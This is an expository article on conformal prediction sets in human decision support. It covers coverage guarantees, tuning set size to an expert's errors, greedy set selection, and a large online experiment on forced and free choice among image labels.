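# Showing people a set of candidate labels instead of a single prediction: ambiguity and accuracy in decision support

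## What a prediction set is and why a person might be shown one

A classifier is a program that sorts cases, such as photographs, scans or passages of text, into a fixed set of categories, called labels. It gives each label a probability. Many classifiers are used for decision support, where the program makes a suggestion and a doctor, an examiner or an annotator gives the final answer. The program usually suggests only the label with the highest probability, called the *single prediction*. It can also show several labels for the same case, called a *prediction set*. Researchers in statistics, machine learning and human factors have studied whether people answer more accurately when they see a prediction set.

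*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a telehealth doctor who sees a classifier's output while examining photographs of skin conditions. Suppose the classifier gives one photograph a probability of 0.55 for eczema, 0.25 for psoriasis, 0.15 for ringworm and 0.05 for melanoma. The system could show the doctor a single prediction, eczema. It could also show a *fixed-length list*, or top-k list, of the k highest-ranked labels for every patient. With k = 3, this patient's list is eczema, psoriasis and ringworm. A third option is a set whose length depends on the case. If the system shows every label with a probability of at least 0.20, this patient's set is eczema and psoriasis, while a clearer photograph with eczema at 0.93 yields a *singleton*, a set with one label.

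A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, but it leaves the doctor more to sort out. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label. *Ambiguity* is what the set leaves for the person to resolve. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) defines it as the expected number of labels in the set.

### Reasons for showing several labels

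The simplest reason to show a person several labels is that the top one may be wrong and the right one ranked just below it. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) reports that, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the top label of one strong classifier of the time was right for 79.3% of photographs, and its top five labels included the right one for 94.5%. Classifiers have improved since, but a better classifier cannot fix every error. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a botanist who could name a plant in the field but has only a blurred picture of its flower. The botanist can then only narrow the answer to a handful of species, because the picture lacks the detail needed to choose among them.

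A doctor who sees a single prediction has to judge whether the classifier is right in this case. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, point out that experts who cannot tell when to trust a prediction may do better working alone. They propose showing a set of labels instead, because people facing many alternatives tend to narrow them to a few before deciding, and a system can do this narrowing for them. They acknowledge a gap in this argument. If the doctor may also choose a label outside the set (*free choice*), she still has to judge when the set has left out the answer. She avoids that judgement only if she must choose from the set (*forced choice*), and then she cannot be right when the set omits the correct label.

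The length of a set can also signal doubt. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) argue that sets of varying length resemble the way people tend to hedge and name alternatives when unsure, since the labels are the alternatives and a long set signals doubt. A doctor who sees four conditions where she usually sees one might ask for another photograph. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, give this reading of set size a theoretical basis. They show that when a classifier receives extra information about its cases, the average set shrinks by an amount between two measures of how informative the addition is, apart from error terms for the calibration and the model. Because the result concerns averages, it gives less support to reading much into the difference between two labels and three for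 one patient. A set alone also does not show how probable each label is, which is why Hullman and colleagues compare sets with probabilities.

A fixed-length list also shows alternatives, but its length doesn't indicate how hard the case is, because every case gets the same number of labels. Such lists are simple and have been widely used. The official ImageNet competition, for example, scored classifiers on their top five labels. Chzhen and colleagues show that a fixed-length list gives the lowest possible error rate when the only constraint is that no list may exceed k labels. But the designer has to pick k in advance and learns the coverage only afterwards, by counting how often the list contained the true label.

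### How conformal prediction finds the cut-off

The cut-off of 0.20 in the skin example came from nowhere. *Conformal prediction* is a method for choosing such a cut-off so that the sets reach a coverage fixed beforehand. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, as Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, recount. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs only a trained classifier and some labelled cases that the classifier did not see in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the steps:

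1. For each of the n held-out cases, the calibration cases, compute a score: 1 minus the classifier's probability for the true label. A score near 1 means that the classifier was badly wrong.
2. Choose the error level, alpha, which is the share of cases in which the set may miss the true label. The target coverage is 1 − alpha.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − alpha), rounding up. This is the cut-off.
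4. For a new case, compute 1 minus the probability for every label, and show each label whose result does not exceed the cut-off.

Nine calibration cases are too few for real use but enough to follow the arithmetic. Let their scores be 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80, and let alpha be 0.1. Then (9 + 1) × 0.9 = 9, and the ninth smallest score is 0.80. A label enters the set if 1 minus its probability is at most 0.80, that is, if its probability is at least 0.20. With alpha at 0.2 the position is the eighth, the cut-off is 0.55, and a label needs a probability of at least 0.45. For three new cases with four possible labels the results are these:

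| Probabilities for A, B, C, D | Single prediction | Fixed-length list, k = 3 | Set, alpha = 0.1 | Set, alpha = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 | A | A, B, C | A | A |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | A | A, B, C | A, B | A |
| 0.30, 0.28, 0.24, 0.18 | A | A, B, C | A, B, C | none |

The empty set in the last row is correct, because the method can meet a low coverage target while showing nothing for the hardest cases. An empty set is of little use to a doctor, and one of the fixes Sadinle and colleagues offer is to show an ordinary single prediction instead. A strict target needs enough calibration cases. With only nine, alpha = 0.05 requires the tenth smallest score, which does not exist, so the cut-off becomes infinite and every set contains every label.

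The method works because of how the scores rank. If the new case and the nine calibration cases come from the same source in no particular order, the unknown score of the new case's true label is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, from smallest to largest. In nine of those ten ranks, the score does not exceed 0.80, so the set contains the true label. The method does not require a good classifier. A poor one reaches the same coverage with larger sets, and if its scores were pure noise, the sets would be random selections of labels, just large enough to contain the true label as often as promised.

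### What the guarantee says and what it leaves open

For n calibration cases with no tied scores, the guarantee is

1 − alpha ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − alpha + 1/(n + 1).

The probability is an average over new cases and possible draws of calibration cases, so the doctor cannot conclude from it that this patient has a 90% chance of having eczema or psoriasis. Hullman and colleagues find this mistake in applied papers, some of which describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. They compare it to the common misreading of a 95% confidence interval.

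Coverage is an average over all cases, so it can be high even when the sets often miss the true label for one group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Sets that always contain the true label for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage. The same problem can arise with rare labels. In an example from Sadinle and colleagues, one of two labels accounts for 95% of cases, and the sets nearly always include it when it is true but can miss the rare label most of the time. Coverage also gives every miss the same weight, even though some are more harmful than others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues motivate prediction sets with a doctor who must rule out stomach cancer even when a stomach ache is the most likely diagnosis, but the cut-off of 0.20 in the skin example excludes melanoma at 0.05 just as it would exclude a harmless rash.

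Without further assumptions about the distribution of cases, a method that guarantees 90% coverage for each individual case has to produce uselessly large sets. Tibshirani and colleagues give a new proof of this known impossibility result. The workable compromise is to guarantee coverage for each label, or for each of several groups chosen in advance, which requires more labelled data.

Coverage also depends on which calibration cases happen to be drawn, since a clinic calibrates once and then keeps using the resulting cut-off. With a 90% target and the nine cases above, Angelopoulos and Bates's formula gives about a 13% chance that long-run coverage is below 80%. With 1,000 calibration cases, long-run coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

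The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. If a clinic buys a new camera or begins to see different patients, its new cases may not be exchangeable with the old ones, and the guarantee no longer holds on such *shifted data*. Hullman and colleagues mention two kinds of methods for handling such shifts. Some give calibration cases different weights, using what is known about the shift. Others adjust the cut-off as recent misses are discovered, which helps only where someone learns the true labels.

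The choice of score affects which cases the sets miss most often. Scoring by 1 minus the probability tends to undercover hard groups of cases and overcover easy ones, which is a problem when the hard cases are the ones where a person wants help. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) instead use a score that adds up the probabilities from the top of the ranking down to the true label. With a thousand labels, this produces needlessly large sets, because the order of the very improbable labels is mostly noise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues therefore devised regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), which add a penalty for each place that a label stands below a chosen rank. At 90% coverage on ImageNet, with the classifier mentioned earlier, APS sets averaged 19.7 labels, fixed-length lists 2.42 (mixing two lengths to hit the target exactly) and RAPS sets 2.00. A heavy penalty keeps RAPS sets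 from growing longer than the shortest fixed-length list that reaches the target, but it reduces coverage in the hard cases. Using another classifier and the heaviest penalty, Angelopoulos and colleagues found the true label in 93% of the sets with at most one label, but in only 83% of those with four to six. A person shown one of these long sets would be correctly warned that the classifier is unsure, but the set would be less likely to contain the true label.

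### From the set to the person's answer

The idea of a classifier that gives several answers is older than its use in helping people make decisions. From the 1950s on, statisticians studied classifiers with a reject option, which give no answer when a case is too uncertain. Ha (1997), in *The optimum class-selective rejection rule*, replaced the refusal with a subset of the most likely labels and looked for the best trade-off between the error rate and the average number of labels. Suppose each extra label adds a fixed penalty, λ. Adding a label with probability p lowers the chance of error by p, so the label is worth adding exactly when p is at least λ. In Ha (1997), *Comparison of class-selective rejection rules for OCR*, this threshold rule, which returns the most likely label if none reaches λ, outperformed two rules of thumb on handwritten digits.

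Sadinle and colleagues later showed that if the true probabilities were known, a threshold of this form would give the smallest average set for any required coverage. Conformal prediction with the simple score is effectively the same rule, with the threshold set using labelled cases. Other work, under names such as reliable or cautious classification, rewarded sets in different ways. Del Coz, Díez and Bahamonde (2009), in *Learning Nondeterministic Classifiers*, borrowed measures from information retrieval, treating the set like a page of search results. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, looked for the set with the highest expected utility, where utility rises when the set contains the true label and falls as the set grows. *Classification Under Ambiguity* (2021) noted that nobody had yet characterised when sets of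 varying size are useful.

In this literature the set is the end product. Ha's rule makes a correct decision whenever the true label is among those selected, however many others stand beside it. Straitouri and colleagues observe that no human expert goes on to choose from the set. Once somebody does, coverage is only part of the result:

**accuracy = coverage × P(person picks the true label when it is in the set) + (1 − coverage) × P(person finds it anyway)**

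The identity only separates cases by whether the set contains the true label, but it shows why high coverage alone does not determine how accurate the person will be. Making the sets larger raises coverage but usually lowers the chance that the person picks correctly from them.

Under forced choice the second term is zero, so accuracy can never exceed coverage. If the system shows one label, the person's accuracy equals the classifier's. If it shows all of them, coverage is 100% and the person is working unaided. As an invented example between these extremes, suppose an expert is right 70% of the time alone. With long sets that have 98% coverage, she picks correctly 80% of the time when the true label is present, so her accuracy is 78.4%. With shorter sets, 90% coverage and 92% correct picks give 82.8%. With even shorter sets, 75% coverage and 98% correct picks give 73.5%. At 90% coverage,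 she has to pick correctly in at least 78% of the cases where the true label is present, or the sets make her less accurate than she is alone. An expert who is right 95% of the time alone cannot gain from forced choice at that coverage, because her accuracy with the sets cannot exceed 90%.

Under free choice, the expert can pick a label outside the set, so she can be right even when the set lacks the true label. If the sets have 90% coverage and she finds the true label in three out of ten of the cases they miss, she gains three percentage points of accuracy. She may also lose accuracy by sometimes choosing a label outside the set when the true label is in it. Which effect is larger depends on how people behave. In the experiment reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), participants were more accurate under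 forced choice, where they had to pick a label from the set.

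## Choosing how many labels to show: a system tuned to the expert's errors

Designers who use conformal prediction usually fix the coverage first, often at 90% or 95%, and accept whatever set sizes follow, without considering who will choose from the sets. Straitouri and colleagues instead search for the error level, alpha, at which a particular expert is most often right when required to choose from the set. That alpha then determines the coverage.

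### How the expert's errors determine the best length

Suppose an expert working alone on a task with four labels picks the true label with probability 0.60 and the three wrong ones with probabilities 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The system now shows her only two labels, the true one and the one she most often confuses with it. If her relative preference between the two stays the same, she picks the true label with probability 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. She would have picked one of the two excluded labels 20% of the time, and three quarters of those answers now go to the true label and the rest to the wrong one.

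Under forced choice, her overall accuracy is 0.75 times the coverage, which beats her unaided 0.60 only if coverage exceeds 0.80. This threshold is the share of her unaided answers that fall on the two labels shown. Other sets also improve her accuracy only if they omit the true label less often than they rule out an answer she would have given.

Longer sets miss less but also rule out less. Suppose the classifier's top label is right 70% of the time, and coverage rises to 95% with two labels and 99% with three, adding her most frequent errors first:

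| Labels shown | Coverage | Correct when the true label is present | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Showing three labels instead of two raises coverage by four points but lowers accuracy by five. Two labels are only slightly better than one here, and if the classifier were right 75% of the time, the expert would do better to accept its single prediction. A more skilled expert would need higher coverage, because she gives fewer wrong answers that a set could rule out.

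### Modelling the expert and searching for alpha

To do this calculation for a real expert, the designer needs her *confusion matrix*, a table that records how often she gives each answer for each true label. Estimating it takes a collection of cases with known labels that she has already answered without help. It covers only choices among all the labels, so Straitouri and colleagues need a model of how she would choose from fewer. They use the multinomial logit model, a standard tool for studying choices between products or routes to work. It gives each option a utility and makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its utility. They set the utility of each label to the logarithm of its entry in the confusion matrix. The exponential undoes the logarithm, which leaves the division from the example:

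**P(expert picks y, given that y is true and in the set S) = C(y, y) / sum of C(y, y′) over all labels y′ in S**

Here C(y, y′) is the probability that the unaided expert answers y′ when the truth is y.

Alpha can take any value between 0 and 1, but the cut-off is always one of the calibration scores, so m calibration cases allow only m different systems. In the earlier example with nine calibration cases, an alpha of 0.15 gives position 10 × 0.85 = 8.5, which rounds up to the ninth score. An alpha of 0.10 gives the same score and therefore the same sets. Trying nine values, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, is enough.

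The search tries all m systems on a second collection of labelled cases, the estimation set. For each case, it builds the system's prediction set and records the probability from the choice formula if the set contains the true label, and zero otherwise. The average over the cases is the expert's estimated accuracy with that system, and the search keeps the alpha with the highest estimate. The calculation is quick and needs no new answers from the expert.

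The estimates depend on which cases the estimation set happens to contain. If it also has m cases, then by the bound that Straitouri and colleagues derive from Hoeffding's inequality, all m estimates lie within

**epsilon = √( ln(m/delta) / 2m )**

of the expert's true accuracies, with probability at least 1 − delta. The m inside the logarithm is the price of comparing m systems at once. The chosen system can be at most two epsilons worse than the best one, since the search may have overrated the winner by one epsilon and underrated the best by another. For delta = 0.1 and m = 1,200, the values in most of their simulations, epsilon is 0.063, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 12.5 percentage points. That is more than many of the gains at stake. They call the bound conservative, and in their simulations the chosen alpha did almost as well as the best one. It also covers only the luck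 of the sample. If the expert does not choose as the formula predicts, the estimates can be wrong however many cases there are.

The usual coverage guarantee does not apply when the search tunes alpha, because the guarantee requires the designer to choose alpha independently of the calibration cases and the search uses those cases to choose it. Straitouri and colleagues therefore rely on the formula for how coverage varies with the calibration set. Over 100 random splits of the data, the coverage of the tuned sets was close to the target and usually a little above it. The search does not use coverage guarantees and could compare sets built in some other way.

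### What the simulations found

For the first simulations Straitouri and colleagues generated artificial tasks with ten labels, trained a simple classifier on each, and drew the expert's answers at random from the choice formula. They varied the difficulty of the task and the skill of the expert. The cells show how accurate the expert was with the tuned sets:

| Classifier alone | Expert alone 0.3 | Expert alone 0.5 | Expert alone 0.7 | Expert alone 0.9 |
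|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The combination adds most when expert and classifier are about equally good. With an accuracy of 0.5 each, they reach 0.68 together, and with 0.9 each they reach 0.98, which removes four fifths of the errors. When one is much better, the two together are barely more accurate than the better one alone. A poor classifier did not reduce a strong expert's accuracy, because the search can always choose sets large enough to leave her nearly unaided.

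A theorem about a different model supports the same conclusion. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) assumes that the person and the algorithm each have a noisy ranking of the same items, where rankings further from the true order are less likely. If both are equally accurate and the algorithm's ranking does not influence the person's, showing the person exactly two items makes the best item strictly more likely to be chosen.

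In the artificial tasks, accuracy rose with alpha up to a peak and then fell. As the worked example suggests, the peak came at a smaller alpha, which means larger sets, for better experts. Averaged over the four experts, the improvement over working alone grew from 48% with ten labels to 69% with a hundred. The improvement was nearly the same with 160 calibration cases as with 1,200.

Straitouri and colleagues then turned to CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 photographs in ten categories with about fifty human answers for each. They used these answers to estimate the confusion matrix of an average person, who is right 94.7% of the time alone, and tried three accurate classifiers:

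| Classifier | Classifier alone | Expert with best fixed-length list | Expert with tuned sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.928 | 0.967 | 0.987 |
| PreResNet-110 | 0.944 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| DenseNet | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.990 |

The expert's error rate fell from 5.3% to between 1.0% and 1.3%, and the tuned sets beat the best fixed-length list with all three classifiers. The sets contained close to one label on average, so for many photographs the expert had no choice to make.

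No person used the system in these simulations. The simulations used human answers only to fill in the confusion matrix, and the choice formula then produced every final decision. The search uses the same formula to choose alpha, so the results measure how well the system works for people who choose as the formula predicts.

The formula probably also overstates how well the system works. In it, the expert's chance of success depends only on the true label and the set, so a blurred cat is as easy for her as a sharp one. She therefore does no worse on photographs that are hard for the classifier, which are the ones where she has to choose between labels. In an appendix, Straitouri and colleagues sort the photographs into three levels of difficulty by how many people labeled them correctly, and give the expert a separate confusion matrix for each level. Her accuracy with the tuned sets drops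 to between 0.981 and 0.987. With ResNet-110, her error rate is 1.9% instead of 1.3%, still far below the 5.3% she has alone.

### Do people choose this way?

The choice formula assumes what economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the odds between two options stay the same regardless of which other options are shown. If the expert is three times as likely to choose the true label as its closest rival when she sees four labels, she must also be three times as likely to choose it when she sees only those two. The assumption holds for any rule that gives each option a fixed value and divides it by the sum of the values of the options shown, as *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* explains for the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice rule. The division by 0.80 in the example follows such a rule.

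Psychologists have known for decades that real choices can depart from the formula. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, Amos Tversky showed in the 1970s that adding an option similar to an existing one changes the odds between the original options. If a doctor is evenly split between eczema and a fungal infection, adding a second, very similar infection to the list may draw answers mostly from the first infection and few from eczema, whereas the formula predicts that it would draw equally from both. Huber, Payne and Puto later found the *attraction effect*, in which adding an inferior option makes one of the existing options more popular. Researchers have reported this effect in perceptual and inference tasks as well as in shopping, according to *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, though some have since questioned how robust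 it is among consumers.

Straitouri and colleagues tested how much such violations would matter. They kept the search the same but changed how the simulated expert chose. A parameter p, between 0 and 1, moves probability from the labels left out of the set to the wrong labels that remain in it. At p = 0, the formula holds. At p = 1, the wrong labels get all of that probability, and narrowing the choice doesn't help the expert unless only one label remains. In the example with two labels and 95% coverage, her accuracy would fall from 0.71 at p = 0 to 0.63 at p = 0.5 and 0.57 at p = 1, and the sets would stop helping her at p = 0.75.

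On CIFAR-10H the simulated expert still gained at p = 1, because many of the sets contained only the right label and she could not choose wrongly. This is reassuring about accurate classifiers, but it is weaker evidence for tasks where most sets have several labels. The values of p also go only as far as the point where narrowing is useless, so the test does not cover cases where narrowing does harm. Such cases could arise if the attraction effect occurs in labelling, since removing a label could then make the expert less likely to pick the true one.

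De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, compared the formula's predictions with answers that participants gave in the experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez. The formula tended to predict higher accuracy than the participants reached, but predicted and actual accuracy rose and fell with alpha in a similar way. The overestimate matters less for the search than for the size of the predicted gains, because the search only has to rank the systems correctly.

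### Leaving out the label that confuses the expert

Tuning alpha changes how far down the classifier's ranking a set goes. It cannot make the set skip a label, because conformal prediction with any of the usual scores takes labels from the top. Yet in the worked example, leaving out the label that confuses the expert most and pairing the true label with one of the 0.10 labels would raise her probability of being right from 0.75 to 0.60/0.70 = 0.86.

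The system does not know which label is true, of course, and whatever it skips may turn out to be the answer. To see how the two effects balance, suppose that labels A and B look alike, and so do C and D. Whichever label is true, the expert alone picks it 60% of the time, its look-alike 20% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. For one case the classifier gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.05. If these probabilities are right, the expert can expect the following:

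| Set shown | Chance that it contains the true label | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| A, B | 0.78 | 0.585 |
| A, C | 0.77 | 0.660 |
| A, B, C | 0.95 | 0.648 |
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 0.600 |

The best set is {A, C}, which conformal prediction cannot produce from this ranking. It contains the true label less often than {A, B} does, and much less often than {A, B, C} does.

De Toni and colleagues give a more extreme example with three labels, whose probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. When the first label is true, the expert picks among all three at random. When the second or third is true, she picks it 60% of the time and otherwise picks the first, so she never confuses the second with the third. The best set is therefore the second and third labels. She always picks correctly from this set when it contains the true label, which gives her an accuracy of 0.35 + 0.25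 = 0.60. The best set available with conformal prediction is all three labels, which gives her an accuracy of 0.49.

So the most accurate system here hides the most probable label, and a doctor might object to that. If the labels were diseases, the system would hide the likeliest one because the doctor is bad at recognising it, and every patient in this group who had that disease would get a wrong diagnosis. Average accuracy would still rise, because each error counts the same, whichever patient it affects. De Toni and colleagues mention fairness in high-stakes uses as a topic for further work.

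Finding the best set for a case is hard in general. Sixteen labels can form 65,535 non-empty sets, and fifty can form about a thousand trillion. Adding labels until accuracy stops rising can miss the best set, because accuracy can fall and then rise again. In another of the paper's examples, accuracy is 0.40 with one label, 0.34 with two and 0.44 with all three.

De Toni and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by linking it to the problem of finding a maximum clique in a network. Each label is a point in the network, and two labels are connected if the expert never confuses them. A clique is a group in which every label is connected to every other, so the expert makes no errors within it. If all the labels are equally probable, the best set is the largest clique. Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, so no fast method can solve every instance unless P = NP. The same link rules out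 a fast method that always comes reasonably close to the best set.

These statements describe the worst case, but De Toni and colleagues found that a simple *greedy* method does well in practice. In round k, the method considers only the classifier's top k labels. It starts from an empty set and repeatedly adds the label that gives the highest estimated accuracy, until it has used all k. After the last round, it returns the best set from any round. In the case above, round two can only build A and then A with B. Round three starts with A and then adds C, which improves the set, whereas B would not. Adding B next lowers the estimate to 0.648, and no set in round four scores above 0.660.

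Each round ends with the top k labels, the set that conformal prediction would show at that length, so the greedy set never has a lower estimated accuracy than a conformal set from the same ranking. The estimate depends on the classifier's probabilities being well calibrated and on the expert following the choice formula. The number of steps grows with the fourth power of the number of labels, which is manageable for sixteen labels but would mean roughly a trillion steps per case for a thousand.

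De Toni and colleagues tried the method on ImageNet16H, a collection of 1,200 photographs in sixteen categories, each with four levels of added distortion. As before, they simulated the expert, using a confusion matrix from real people's unaided answers:

| Distortion | Expert alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
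| 95 | 0.859 | 0.895 | 0.946 | 0.951 |
| 110 | 0.771 | 0.857 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| 125 | 0.603 | 0.792 | 0.860 | 0.874 |

The greedy method did as well here as an exhaustive search through all the sets. It beat conformal prediction by at most 1.4 points, whereas the conformal sets improved on the expert working alone by 6 to 26 points. Both methods had an advantage in this comparison, since the conformal sets used the alpha that turned out best on the test photographs, and the greedy method was given the exact formula that generates the expert's answers. With real people, the greedy method would not have that formula, and its lead may disappear.

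The accuracy gap between greedy and conformal sets is wider when the expert makes more errors and there are more labels. In an artificial task with fifty labels, an expert who was right 38% of the time alone reached 72.7% accuracy with the best conformal sets and 81.8% with the greedy sets. In a ten-label task that De Toni and colleagues examined, the greedy sets were larger on average than the conformal ones, but two to three times less likely to show the true label together with the one the expert most often mistakes for it. Coverage was a poor guide to which sets were better. In one task with a weak classifier, conformal sets with 64% coverage gave 34.0% accuracy, while greedy sets with 50% coverage gave 36.4%.

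### Several experts, and decisions in sequence

Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, extend the idea from one expert to a team and select which members answer each case. Every expert first answers unaided. The system uses these answers and the experts' confusion matrices to estimate which label in the conformal set is true, and keeps the experts who seem reliable for that label. Those experts choose again, this time from the set, and their majority vote decides the final label. In simulations on CIFAR-10H with five experts, accuracy was between 98.1% and 98.5%.

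In the same comparison, Paat and Shen report accuracy of 96.6% to 97.7% for the single-expert system of Straitouri and colleagues. The original paper reported 98.7% to 99.0% with the same three kinds of classifier but more calibration cases. Compared with the original figures, five experts who may each have to answer twice would do no better than one expert using that system. Paat and Shen also set alpha close to zero instead of tuning it, and in their experiments with DenseNet the sets averaged between four and six of the ten labels.

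*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses the set to decide whether to involve a person. If the set contains one label, the system accepts it. Otherwise it sends the case to the expert who, judging by past errors, can best tell the labels in the set apart. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a person and an AI build the set together. The aim is to improve the set, and no one makes a final choice from it.

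All of these systems need some description of how people err. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, use trial and error instead. Participants played a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire one tile at a time. An AI agent scored the burning tiles, and players could choose only tiles that scored within a margin of the best. The margin can go from 0, which leaves almost no choice, to 1, which allows every tile.

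To find the best margin, the algorithm tries a few values on players, measures how well the players do, and then tests more values near the ones that work. This is efficient because a small random boost to the scores makes average results change smoothly with the margin, so each trial also gives information about nearby values. In the study, 1,600 participants played 16,000 games. Players given the narrowed choices did about 30% better than players without help, and a little over 2% better than the AI agent playing alone.

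## Making people choose from the set: an experiment with 2,751 participants

In the simulations, the choice formula produced the expert's answers. For this experiment, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants for online studies. They collected 194,407 answers about distorted photographs, each shown with a set of possible labels. Participants had to choose from the set in one version of the questionnaire, but could also pick a label outside it in the other.

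### The photographs and the sets

The 1,200 photographs come from ImageNet16H, the collection De Toni and colleagues used for their simulations, and have the second-highest of its four levels of distortion. Each shows one of sixteen kinds of animal, vehicle or household object, such as an elephant, truck or knife. Participants who could choose from all sixteen labels were right 76.0% of the time.

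The experiment used a version of VGG-19, a neural network design from 2014, that other researchers had trained further on distorted photographs. It correctly labelled 84.8% of the photographs outside the calibration set. The design was already old by the time of the experiment, but four others from the same era did worse on these photographs, with accuracies between 69% and 83% (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024, *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*). A participant who always accepted VGG-19's top label would have scored almost nine percentage points higher than one working alone, so sets are only worth showing here if they lead to more than 84.8% accuracy.

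Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez calibrated on 120 of the photographs, which allows 120 cut-offs. For any one photograph, these can produce only sixteen sets: the top label, the top two, and so on up to all sixteen. The questionnaires covered all 19,200 combinations of photograph and set, with an average of about ten answers each. The researchers could therefore look up how people had answered with exactly the sets that any cut-off produces, without using a choice formula. When a cut-off gave an empty set, they let participants choose from all sixteen labels.

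### Are shorter sets easier to choose from?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez draw on research about choice overload to assume that shortening a set never makes people less accurate, as long as the true label stays in it. This assumption rules out the attraction effect described earlier. They use two versions of it, one about averages and one about individuals.

*Interventional monotonicity* is the version about averages. It applies to two sets for the same photograph when both contain the true label and the longer set includes every label in the shorter one. The share of people who answer correctly must be at least as high with the shorter set. An experimenter can test this by showing the two sets to different people.

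*Counterfactual monotonicity* is the version about individuals. If a participant correctly picks "truck" from six labels, she would also have picked it from any shorter version of the set that still included "truck", with everything else unchanged. If she gets it wrong, she would also have got it wrong with any longer version. No experiment can check this directly, because a participant can see a photograph for the first time only once. This assumption is stronger than the one about averages. If it holds for every individual, it must hold on average, but it could hold on average even if some people did worse with shorter sets, provided enough others did better.

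To test the version about averages, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez sorted the photographs into five equal groups by how often people got them right, because they had too few answers to judge each photograph separately. Within each group, they compared accuracy across set lengths, using only sets that contained the true label. In the three harder groups, participants were more accurate with shorter sets. In the two easiest groups, almost everyone was right whatever the length.

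The comparison may favour short sets. A two-label set contains the true label only if the classifier ranked that label first or second, whereas a set of all sixteen always contains it. The short sets in each group therefore come from photographs on which the classifier did well, and people may have found some of those photographs easier too. Sorting the photographs into five broad groups by difficulty reduces this problem but is unlikely to remove it. Averaging over about two hundred photographs could also hide an attraction effect that occurs for particular combinations of labels.

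### What one answer reveals about other cut-offs

The search described earlier used the choice formula to estimate how accurate the expert would be at each cut-off. Without a formula, the system has to try cut-offs on real people and measure how accurate they are. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. During the search, people given a poor cut-off are more likely to answer wrongly.

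An ordinary bandit algorithm needs 120 answers just to try 120 cut-offs once. Counterfactual monotonicity reduces this to about seven, because one answer also shows what would have happened with other sets. Suppose that a photograph shows a truck, and that the classifier ranks "truck" third, behind "car" and "boat":

| Labels shown | Participant's answer | Would have been right with | Would have been wrong with | Still unknown |
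|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 6 | truck | top 3 to 5 | top 1 and 2 | top 7 to 16 |
| Top 6 | car | – | top 1 and 2, top 7 to 16 | top 3 to 5 |
| Top 2 | car | – | top 1 | top 3 to 16 |

Some of these conclusions hold without any assumption, because people who must choose from the set can't pick "truck" if the set doesn't include it. The others depend on counterfactual monotonicity.

The algorithm starts with the middle cut-off. If the participant answers correctly, the algorithm can infer the result for every stricter cut-off, since those give the same set or a shorter one. If she answers incorrectly although the set included the true label, it can infer the result for every looser cut-off. If the set left out the true label, it can infer the result for every stricter cut-off, since those would leave the label out too. Each answer therefore gives results for about half of the cut-offs or more,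 and the algorithm continues with a new photograph from the middle of those that remain. Once it has a result for every cut-off, it drops any whose accuracy is clearly below that of another and starts the next round with the rest.

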